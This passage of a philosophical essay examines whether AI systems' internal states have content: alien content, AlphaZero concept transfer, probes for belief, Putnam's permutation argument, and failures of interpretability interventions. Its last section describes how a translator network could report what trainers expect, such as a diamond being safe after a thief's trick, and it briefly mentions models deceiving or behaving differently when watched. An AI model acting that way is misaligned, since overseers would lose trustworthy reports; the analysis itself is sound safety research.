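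By 1991 Stich had also come to doubt that the argument, even if it succeeded, would show that there are no beliefs. He now thought that this conclusion required a theory of reference. If a term refers only to things that fit nearly everything a theory says about them, a few mistakes in our ordinary psychology would mean that there are no beliefs, and similar mistakes in science would mean that most of what it describes doesn't exist. If a causal chain is enough for a term to refer, as Lycan held, it is hard to see how anything could show that beliefs don't exist. Even "phlogiston", early chemists' name for a substance they thought burning released, might turn out to refer to oxygen. Stich came to think that intuition does not settle such cases, so if common sense is badly wrong about the mind, the claim that there are no beliefs is neither true nor false.

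## Two rival views: content we have no words for, and content read from behaviour

Stich's argument depends on the premise that a belief-like state has a truth condition only if our intuitive interpretation function assigns it one. Some philosophers reject the idea behind this premise because they think an AI system could have contents that match no human concept. If so, when our function assigns a state no truth condition, that may only show the limits of our concepts. Others hold that beliefs belong to a whole system and not to its parts, so a part need not have content of its own.

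### Content that no human concept matches

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, call content of this kind *alien*. Alien content would be useless in many AI systems. People build an image classifier to answer a question they already have, such as whether a picture shows a duck or a goose, and its outputs help them only if the contents are familiar. But people also build systems to find things nobody has thought of.

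Suppose people in some community are dying younger than they used to, and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and much else into a data-mining system, which picks out one crucial factor. The system's examples of this factor include a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor could be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. Or it could cut across "disease", "violence" and all our other categories, so that we could study the examples and still not know what sort of thing the factor was.

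In this case we at least know what kind of content the system has. It sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, just as "poisonous" sorts berries, and people might learn to sort them the same way by studying examples. Stich could probably accept this. The factor causes the system's state in an ordinary way, and the state applies a property to a thing. The state may well therefore have a truth condition that we can't yet put into words.

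Cappelen and Dever's other example is harder for Stich. A map-making system is free to redesign its own methods. It might adopt a non-Euclidean geometry, combine spatial, temporal and political relations in one layout, and use symbols whose meanings all depend on one another. Eventually we might not recognise its products as maps. They might contain nothing that works like a name, a predicate or "and", so Tarski's clauses would have nothing to apply to, and on Stich's account the maps would be neither true nor false. Cappelen and Dever think the maps could still represent something. They even suggest that the language model GPT-3, if it means anything by its sentences, might be using English words to express contents of its own that are not truth conditions, such as complicated constraints on probabilities.

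Chalmers loosens the requirements on the attitude rather than on the content. Even a thermostat can have what he calls *generalized* propositional attitudes, so an interpreter could record that the data-mining system treats certain patients as having the factor without first deciding whether the system believes anything. But a generalized attitude is still an attitude towards a proposition, so the map-maker would fit his scheme only if each of its maps expressed a proposition, even one that no existing language can state.

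### Bridging and integration

Translation works only if both languages can express the same content, so nobody can translate alien content into our language. Cappelen and Dever propose two substitutes for translation. *Bridging* means finding content we can already express that is close enough for the purpose. *Integration* means acquiring the alien concept and using it ourselves.

The easiest ways to describe content we have no words for rely on similarity or overlap. Two people who associate slightly different things with a name can still use it to talk to each other. A description of a painting captures part of what the painting represents. Similarly, "something like an infection" might capture part of what the data-mining system has found.

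When no content matches closely, an interpreter can look for one that plays a similar role. On one view, someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so there is no proposition to translate. A listener can still take it as "I am in pain" and respond sensibly. Cappelen and Dever point out that philosophers who disagree about the nature of content could understand one another in the same way. Lewis, for instance, took the content of "I am hungry" to be a property, *being hungry*, that speakers ascribe to themselves. A philosopher who thinks all contents are propositions can map this property to the proposition that that particular speaker is hungry.

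An interpreter could build such a bridge even for GLIM NEAR, the state that sent Stich-style animals home by a different path, perhaps by matching it to "the usual path is risky tonight". The match would help predict what the animal does, but that would not show that the state had this content before anyone made the match. A near match is also most likely to mislead in unfamiliar situations, where the alien content and ours may diverge.

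Integration avoids this problem but is harder to achieve. Anyone can define "gloobish" as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", but this definition tells us nothing about the feature. Cappelen and Dever call this *semantic deference* and compare it to defining "iliadic" as whatever a certain Greek phrase means, which doesn't help someone who knows no Greek. We want *metasemantic deference*, in which our relation to the system makes "gloobish" mean the feature itself, much as a layperson's relation to physicists makes "muon" mean muons.

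It isn't clear that people can defer to an AI system in this way. Deferring to experts may involve respecting their knowledge, and the system may not know anything. It also isn't clear that deference can pass meanings from a machine to a human as it does between humans. To find out, we would first have to know what gives the system's states their contents.

### When the rules for meaning are alien too

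Cappelen and Dever argue that what determines content could differ between humans and machines. Kripke's causal chains determine what our names refer to partly because we let the chain, rather than our descriptions, decide whom we are talking about. If people let their descriptions decide instead, their names would work as Russell thought ours do. An AI system might differ from us even more. GPT-3 learned from web pages archived by the organisation Common Crawl, so perhaps the way Common Crawl extracts and stores text helps to determine what GPT-3's sentences mean.

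If the rules can vary this much, it is hard to see how any interpretation could be excluded. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs and follows no conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings differently, from the positions of their quartz crystals.

Their answer is to ask what content is for, and they compare content with a recession. Creatures without money could have a recession by bartering less, but not by all needing haircuts, because a recession is a kind of economic slowdown. Similarly, causal chains are a sensible basis for the reference of names because people use names to collect and pass on information about distant things. If an AI system helped to steer the global economy, it would be reasonable to interpret its states as probability distributions over strategies in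 a game, provided this made sense of how well it spotted opportunities and acted on them. Interpreting the positions of the crystals in this way would not make sense of anything the rock does.

This deals with the rock, but it means we can recognise alien content only if it does a job we understand. Cappelen and Dever accept that some systems might have nothing like action or the weighing of evidence. They suggest that we could then ask what action and rational assessment are for, and repeat that kind of question with no fixed limit. But as we repeat it, it becomes hard to say how a state with unrecognisable content would differ from a state with none.

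### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

There is some experimental evidence for the milder kind of alien content. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reported that probes could nonetheless read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans lack and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

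They treated a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activation space. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for directions that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one. The idea is that if AlphaZero chose a plan because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present when AlphaZero follows the plan. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. They also favoured directions with mostly zero entries, to exclude irrelevant information.

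The researchers first tested whether each direction was useful for teaching. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the direction's concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always worked better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions.

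The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no names or descriptions of the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
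|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore less certain than the reported error suggests.

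The grandmasters may also have become more willing to try strange moves in general. The researchers raise this possibility, though they note that players at this level look for surprising moves all the time. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped test this explanation. The researchers did make a similar comparison with early versions of AlphaZero, which learned much more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

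One of the puzzles shows how foreign the concepts were. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out better in the long run. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination was new. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four after training. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common for AlphaZero.

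The result makes it risky to conclude that a state has no content because nobody can label it. The grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero's states that neither they nor the researchers could put into words. It is less clear that this was integration. They may have formed their own concept that often leads to the same moves, which would be closer to bridging. They also shared a board, rules and an aim with AlphaZero, so the case resembles the data-mining system much more than the map-maker. The researchers had discarded every concept that failed their teaching test, so we cannot tell from the study whether any of the rejected directions had content that nobody could learn.

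### New words for a model's concepts

Outside chess, people may need words as well as examples. Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, illustrates the problem in *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023) with the Korean word *jeong*. It means a non-romantic affection, stronger than liking but weaker than love, that develops only over time. Kim thinks outsiders can come to understand it, but only by learning a lot about Korean culture.

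Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend coining words for the concepts of language models. Even where a model seems to share one of our concepts, they expect careful study to reveal differences. Researchers who call a unit the "sentiment" unit because it roughly tracks whether a review is positive may stop looking for ways it doesn't track sentiment. A new word reminds them that they have yet to find out what it means. People can also combine it with words they already know.

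Hewitt and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, we may be able to describe any concept in existing words. They argue that new words are still useful, because nobody could talk easily about houses if they had to describe one each time instead of saying "house". This is a good reason to coin words for convenience, but it gives less support to the claim that their content is alien, since a word that abbreviates a long English description has a content we could already express.

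They tested the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a word w to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged:

choose E(w) to minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

E(w) is the list of numbers, x is a prompt containing the new word, y⁺ is a preferred response and y⁻ is a rejected one. The loss L falls as the model learns to favour y⁺, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones.

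Two of the new words were used to teach Gemma human concepts. One was for requesting responses of a given length. Gemma met requests for long answers much more often with this word than with the ordinary English instruction, which never worked in the tests. The other was for requesting variety. Ten random guesses at a secret number from 1 to 9 have a 69% chance of including it. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance. The new word made its guesses far more varied.

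The third experiment, which matters more here, instead trained a new word on Gemma's own scores. Gemma wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as y⁺ and y⁻. They wrote the new word as "good" with a marker to show that it meant whatever Gemma scores highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused on the grounds that it could not provide unsafe recipes. The word therefore combined with ordinary English at least roughly as it should, even though they had never trained Gemma on "not" with the new word. The difference in Gemma's own scores was small, at 3.8 against 3.2 out of 5.

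In Cappelen and Dever's terms, this is only semantic deference. The researchers could use the word without knowing what it referred to, as we could use "gloobish". But using it gave them a way to investigate, and they found that refusals were often among the responses Gemma scored lowest.

### Reading beliefs from behaviour

Davidson's interpreter, unlike Lewis's, can use only what people say and do and the circumstances in which they do it. If people utter a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it's raining. But this follows only if they are usually right about the rain, so the interpreter has to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time.

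An interpreter following Davidson's *principle of charity* starts by assuming that most of what speakers believe is true and that their beliefs fit together. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this assumption concerns easy questions. An interpreter should assume that speakers know whether there are chairs in the room, not that they are right about monetary policy. Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything there is to know about what someone believes and means, with nothing further hidden in the brain.

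Daniel Dennett proposed a similar test that doesn't require language. You can predict a chess computer's moves without knowing anything about its program if you assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose well. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. He held that any system whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

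*Interpretationism*, the view that Davidson and Dennett share, changes what it means for a state to be uninterpreted. In the earlier example, a network always finds the prize even though neither of its two units, taken alone, carries any information about where the prize is. An interpretationist can say the network knows where the prize is without assigning a content to either unit. The units would then be like the letter P, which helps to spell "Paris" but doesn't stand for part of the city. Many of a language model's features might also contribute to what the model knows without having contents of their own.

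The usual objection is that a system's internal workings matter too. A large enough look-up table could behave exactly like a person, and an interpretationist who considers only behaviour would have to attribute the same beliefs to it. Such a table could never fit in the universe, but the example suggests that behaviour is evidence of belief rather than what belief consists in.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) also start from behaviour, though they say they are not functionalists. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France and it answers "Paris", they think it is obvious that it understood the question. They argue that findings about a model's internals are neither necessary nor sufficient to show what it is thinking.

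The argument that inner patterns aren't necessary uses an imagined speaker who usually produces sentences by crude shortcuts. A separate grammar module in the speaker's brain has corrected these shortcuts in the past, so the speaker is following the rules of grammar even though a scan taken in mid-sentence would reveal only the shortcuts. A teacher could have done the correcting just as well. The argument that inner patterns aren't sufficient uses an imagined group of neurons, in the shape of Argentina, that lights up whenever you think about Aristotle. Nobody would conclude that you were thinking about Argentina. Likewise, a picture that strongly activates a unit may look like a dog's snout to us without the unit representing snouts.

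The second argument works well against anyone who labels a unit only by what activates it. It is much less effective against the Othello experiments. Changing the network state labelled as a square's contents changed the network's moves as you would expect from the label, whereas the shape of Argentina has no such role in your thoughts about Aristotle.

### Could anything untranslatable be a language?

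Davidson's approach raises doubt about whether a language could be wholly untranslatable into ours. Suppose someone says that certain creatures have such a language. We would want to know why their noises count as a language rather than, say, humming. Any good evidence that the creatures were making statements would seem to be evidence of what they were stating, so it would help us start translating.

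Davidson added an argument about truth. A defender of an untranslatable language has to say that its sentences could be true even though we cannot translate them. But Tarski's account explains truth for a foreign sentence by pairing it with a translation, as in "'La neve è bianca' is true if and only if snow is white". Davidson doubted that we can understand truth independently of translation. He thought partial failures of translation were no clearer, because when a speaker applies a word oddly, we often cannot say whether they have a different concept or just a different opinion.

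Cappelen and Dever answer that an interpreter could use all of Davidson's methods and still get no translation. We might recognise that a system was classifying things intelligently but find that none of our categories matched its own. They also say that Davidson's methods may not apply, because they require beliefs and desires or rational action. An AI system might have nothing like desires, and states only loosely like beliefs. The contents of its states might then depend on its relation to the people who built it to serve their own desires.

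AlphaZero is a fairly good example for the first answer. The grandmasters could tell that its moves were purposeful because they knew its aim was to win, even when they had no concept for the idea behind the moves. Davidson could reply that they learned to apply the idea after seeing a few examples, so human language could grow to include it, and that they already shared many other chess concepts with AlphaZero. His argument works best against a complete failure of interpretation, as with the map-maker, and nobody has yet built a system like that.

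The other answer is weaker. Cappelen and Dever repeat it in *Going Whole Hog*, but most of that book argues that language models do have beliefs and desires, in which case Davidson's methods can be applied to them. An interpretationist would deny that the states of a system with neither had content.

The remaining dispute is whether a state can have content that nobody could recognise. Davidson has given no reason to rule out undetectable content unless facts about meaning are limited to what interpreters could discover. Someone who rejects that limit can believe in undetectable content but cannot tell which states have it.

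### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein agree with Davidson that beliefs have to be mostly accurate and coherent, but they look for them inside the model. Researchers can gauge a person's confidence by offering bets, but a language model can't receive the winnings and might not want them. They can, however, inspect and change every number inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, which is some way the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark to produce text. They propose four standards for such a representation, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

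*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. This can't be enough, because on any list of settled facts "true" and "accepted by scientists" apply to the same sentences, so accuracy can't show which one the representation tracks. The probes that failed on negated sentences had been mostly right on the original ones.

*Coherence* requires consistent answers across rewordings and logical combinations. A model that accepts "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should also accept the two halves in reverse order. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model should accept that the number is even or odd. However, a representation of what is true in some imaginary world could also be perfectly coherent.

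*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for every subject, from cities to numbers. The evidence is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated.

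*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards *false* and the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. The test is often less straightforward, because the effects of a belief depend on the model's goals. For example, a model can use a true belief either to inform people or to deceive them.

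Herrmann and Levinstein chose these standards partly because they are useful to people studying the model. They acknowledge that a representation that played the role of a belief would not count as one if we could not easily interpret or measure it. That is reasonable for a tool meant to check whether a model is honest. But we cannot use the standards to find out how many of a model's belief-like states are uninterpretable, because the standards exclude such states by definition.

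### Are probes too fragile?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that this approach can find beliefs. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a proposition and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for practical purposes. An engineer may believe that a bridge will hold and still plan on the assumption that it won't. States of acceptance guide action, fit together and occur in every subject, so many of them would meet the standards for belief. Telling the two apart requires varying the circumstances, because what a person accepts can change with the consequences of being wrong, while what they believe should change only with the evidence. Training probes on lists of true and false sentences doesn't vary either the consequences or the evidence.

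Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When a language model writes a couplet, researchers can sometimes identify a state for the rhyme word it is planning to use, but a state for an alternative rhyme may also influence the line. A philosopher they discuss took this as a sign that the model had not committed to the first word in the way a person with an intention would. Friedman and Duede reply that people often make plans that allow for a backup. The same internal evidence fits both readings, and they think we would have to see how the model behaves in many situations to choose between them.

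They argue that researchers should start with behaviour and vary the model's training, prompts, tools and conversation history. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where studying an ostrich feather would never lead anyone to discover flight. In one of their examples, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked language models for their opinions on questions such as banning single-use plastics, and had them make a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the question or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted. Engineers can use this result without deciding whether the models believed anything.

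Friedman and Duede largely set aside whether language models have mental states, so they are not interpretationists. They also accept that internal methods can contribute. Their argument shows that a probe used in a single setting cannot identify a belief, but researchers could run the same probe while varying the evidence and the stakes. Combining the two methods should separate belief from acceptance better than either would alone.

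Evidence from behaviour can be just as fragile. Feng and colleagues' probe still worked fairly well on a model they had trained to give wrong answers. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models' reports about their own workings are often misleading, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. They argue more convincingly against Herrmann and Levinstein's claim that language models provide too little behaviour to study. Models now search the web, write and run code, and send emails, so there is much more to observe than in 2024.

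### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan gives content a smaller role, as an explanatory gloss on a mechanism. As Stich describes her view in *Replies to Critics*, a computational theory of vision specifies a mechanism in purely mathematical terms. Contents are not part of that specification, and theorists add them to explain why, in a particular setting, the mathematics amounts to seeing. On this view, a complete description of the Othello network's arithmetic would not need to mention a board. The labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" would explain why the arithmetic counts as keeping track of a game. A state would have the same effects without a label, and researchers would need to label it only if this helped to explain some ability of the network.

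Egan directed her argument at Stich, who had claimed in 1983 that content has no place in scientific psychology. He replies that she may be talking about a different kind of content. His example is Mrs. T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. She could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she no longer knew whether assassinated people die, or what death is. Stich thinks we would not ordinarily say she still believed that McKinley was assassinated, because she had lost nearly all the related beliefs. But her visual system would still track edges and surfaces, so on Egan's account the contents of her visual states would be unchanged.

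The same distinction applies to language models. A probe may show that a state tracks assassinations, as Mrs. T's visual states track edges. To show that the model believes someone was assassinated, researchers would also have to show that it connects the state with death, murder and related concepts.

Stich also concedes a good deal to Egan. Successful research on biases in reasoning, and on how children come to understand other minds, does seem to rely on ordinary beliefs and desires, and he is puzzled that such a vague and context-dependent notion works so well there. He has also come to distrust his old method of consulting his own intuitions, and those of a few colleagues and students, about imaginary cases. Later studies suggested that other people's intuitions often differ. This is a problem for his claim about uninterpreted states, which assumes that we share one intuitive interpretation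 function. If people's intuitions assign contents to different states, a state that one person's function leaves uninterpreted may have a truth condition under someone else's.

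## Does causal role settle on one meaning?

Several contents may fit a state's causal role equally well, so the role may not settle what the state means when people's intuitions disagree. An interpreter who picks one of these contents has labeled the state without finding out what it means. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument that such rival readings always exist.

### Swapping a cat and a cherry

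Suppose the world contains only two objects, a cat called Tom and a cherry called Bing. A mind in this world has a name for each of them, a predicate FURRY and a relation BIGGER. Putnam's method is to choose a *permutation*, a rule that exchanges objects with one another, and to apply it to every component at once. Here the only possible exchange swaps Tom and Bing:

| Component | Usual reading | Permuted reading |
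|---|---|---|
| TOM | Tom | Bing |
| BING | Bing | Tom |
| FURRY | applies to Tom | applies to Bing |
| BIGGER | applies to (Tom, Bing) | applies to (Bing, Tom) |

On the usual reading, TOM IS FURRY is true because Tom is furry. On the permuted reading, the same thought is about the cherry, but it is still true because FURRY now applies to the cherry. BING IS FURRY is false on both readings, and TOM IS BIGGER THAN BING is true on both. Longer thoughts also keep their truth values, because Tarski's clauses determine these from the truth of shorter thoughts, and a thought about everything covers the same two objects on either reading. A world of ten objects allows 3,628,800 readings, including the usual one. In the version of the argument summarised in PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, "cat" applies to cats*, which might be cherries.

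The permuted FURRY applies to an object if and only if the object's partner in the swap is furry. If someone shaves Tom, the permuted FURRY stops applying to Bing, and TOM IS FURRY becomes false on both readings. The two readings therefore give each whole thought the same truth conditions and differ only in which objects it concerns. Loewer's function that swaps cats and dogs does change the truth conditions, because it changes what "cat" refers to without adjusting "on the mat" to compensate.

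The natural objection is that Tom causes TOM to become active and Bing does not. An experimenter could hide the cat, then the cherry, and see which one affects TOM. According to PhilPapers, Putnam always answered that this was "just more theory". On his view, the word "causes" also needs interpreting, and the permuted reading can interpret it so that "Tom causes TOM" comes out true of the cherry. Azzouni points out that requiring a set of sentences to be true can do little by itself to fix what their words refer to. The objection would therefore fail if it only added a sentence about causes to the set. David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that it does more, because it requires a reading to fit the actual causes, however that reading interprets the word "causes".

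Lewis seems to be right, and the point is clearer with a neural network. The interpreter is outside the network and describes its causal relations in ordinary English, so the meaning of "causes" doesn't depend on how the network is interpreted.

Causal role does less to settle meaning when a network has little connection to the world. If you rotate an Othello board 180 degrees, the rules and starting position stay the same, and square C4 lands where F5 was. Suppose an interpreter says that the Othello network's state for C4 is really about F5, that the word "C4" in its data names F5, and so on for every square. The network trained on random legal games, whose statistics are the same after the rotation, so this reading fits its workings and data as well as the usual one. Only the way people use the word "C4" rules it out.

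### Any algorithm, any network

Putnam's argument keeps the states fixed and varies what they refer to. Someone who interprets a network must also decide which patterns count as states, which gives them much more freedom. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, describes a small circuit that receives two pairs of inputs and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One part, D₁, stores whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, stores the final answer. No part stores whether the second pair matches, but that pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. A mapping that compares D₁ and D₂ can therefore "find" the missing variable, although it might be more accurate to say that the mapping computes it.

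Denis Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the mapping, researchers can find every step of any algorithm for a task in any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered off in a list, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
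- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Their proof exploits a gap in the state-swapping test for causal abstraction described earlier. A researcher uses a mapping φ to translate an activation h into new coordinates φ(h), swaps some of these with coordinates from another run, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. Since no layer loses information about the input, φ can arrange the coordinates to match the algorithm's steps. After a swap, the coordinates often form a combination that no ordinary input produces. φ⁻¹ can send that combination to any activation, so the researcher can choose a mapping that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The network then passes the test because the mapping already contains the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

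Their experiments produced such mappings even for networks that can't do the task. One test used short texts in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to pick the other person. Mappings that were themselves neural networks matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps in untrained language models with random weights. A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect throughout the model's training. Linear mappings did well only as the model improved.

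Complex mappings did not always succeed. On a pair-matching task, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% with every mapping, apparently because the mapping networks were too small. So although the theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, researchers may not be able to find it.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers who use only simple mappings can still end up with too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try nearly every explanation.

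They began by deleting parts of the network to see which sub-networks, or *circuits*, could perform the task alone. They found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate such as "and" or "or". Suppose a unit takes the value 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on, and 1 when both are on. If values above 0.25 count as "on", the unit means *at least one input is on*. If only values above 0.75 count, it means *both inputs are on*. The choices for different units have to fit together, but the circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in all.

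Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places where the network might carry it out. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 placements that passed every swap. These included placements of both algorithms, so even a perfect score did not show which one the network used. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't settle where in a network each of the algorithm's variables is.

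XOR has only four possible inputs on which an explanation could fail, and many of the rival explanations differ only in where they place the same algorithm. But the problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks and also do far more tasks, so it is hard to predict whether they would have more readings or fewer.

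Interpretability papers rarely discuss this problem. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten of them and found that none had a section on the assumptions that would single out one explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when analysing circuits, and concluded that the evidence is not robust to reasonable changes in those choices.

### Interventions that create the role they seem to find

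An intervention can also give a state an effect that it never has in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network with three hidden units that simply copies its input x to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

When the network runs normally, the third unit alone determines the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, giving (1, 0, 1), and on 5, giving (5, 0, 5), then copies the second run's position along the direction "first and second units up together" into the first run. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the second run. The direction passes the swap test and so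 appears to store the input, but the output changed only because the swap carried part of the difference in the first unit over to the second.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on texts like the one about Juana and Kristi. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that no preference was left. Swapping a whole set of units in the eighth layer slightly increased the preference (−8%), but swapping only one learned direction within those units reduced it by 46.7%. This reduction shrank to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. A direction elsewhere in the model kept nearly all of its effect under the same check (127.5%, down from 140.7%), so the method can also find states that the model uses.

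Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network lends some support to the objection, because rotating its hidden space makes the "illusory" direction look like the genuine one.

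Grant and colleagues later generalised the problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). They define a *hidden pathway* as any unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour during an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out how often interventions use them. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see whether an intervention had depended on them.

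One method learns which direction to swap. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successes came mainly from the planted pathways, except when those pathways kept every unit within its normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on abnormal activity in later units. In one test on an unmodified Qwen model, Liu and Chen barred the method from the directions it would normally use, and about 30% of successes then relied on such activity. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring, but the detector is unreliable when every unit stays within its usual range and only the combination is unnatural.

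Part of the trouble is that researchers usually train such methods to produce as large an effect as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied a language model that judged film reviews. Swapping the model's whole final state changed its preference by a certain amount, T, while swapping one learned direction within that state changed it by 3T. They prove that the effects of a direction and of everything at right angles to it approximately add up to the effect of the whole:

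effect of the direction + effect of the rest ≈ effect of the whole state

The rest of the state must therefore have pushed the model back by about 2T. Training the method to aim for an effect of T, instead of the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess. So a larger effect does not prove that a researcher has isolated the state more cleanly.

### A translator that makes its trainers right

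Putnam's argument has a practical counterpart when people train a second network, the translator, to put the first one's states into English, as some proposals for eliciting a model's hidden knowledge require. Suppose the first network, the predictor, forecasts what will happen to a diamond in a vault. Trainers ask the translator whether the diamond will still be there, and reward it for giving the answer they would give. Suppose also that the translator is honest in the narrow sense that it chooses a mapping from English words to the predictor's states and then reports whatever is true under that mapping.

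Training will favour any mapping that makes the trainers' answers true. One such mapping connects "diamond" with the predictor's state for diamonds, but another might connect it with the state for eggs if the two states behave alike in all the training questions. Truth under a chosen interpretation, which logicians call *model-theoretic truth*, is easy to achieve. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard logic has some interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know ways to construct one. A translator could work out what its trainers would say, then construct an interpretation of the predictor that makes their answers true. If a thief fooled the trainers with a photograph of the diamond, the translator would agree with them that the diamond was safe.

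Asking more questions doesn't remove every bad reading. A reading that makes some sentences true also makes everything that follows from them true, so questions whose answers follow from earlier ones test nothing new. Penalising complicated mappings would remove many constructed readings but could leave a simple mapping to the wrong state. The predictor also can't object to a bad translation the way a speaker of a human language can. *Putnam's Paradox* includes a joke about a philosopher who dismisses a counterexample to his theory because he had intended that there be none, and a translator with these incentives is in much the same position.

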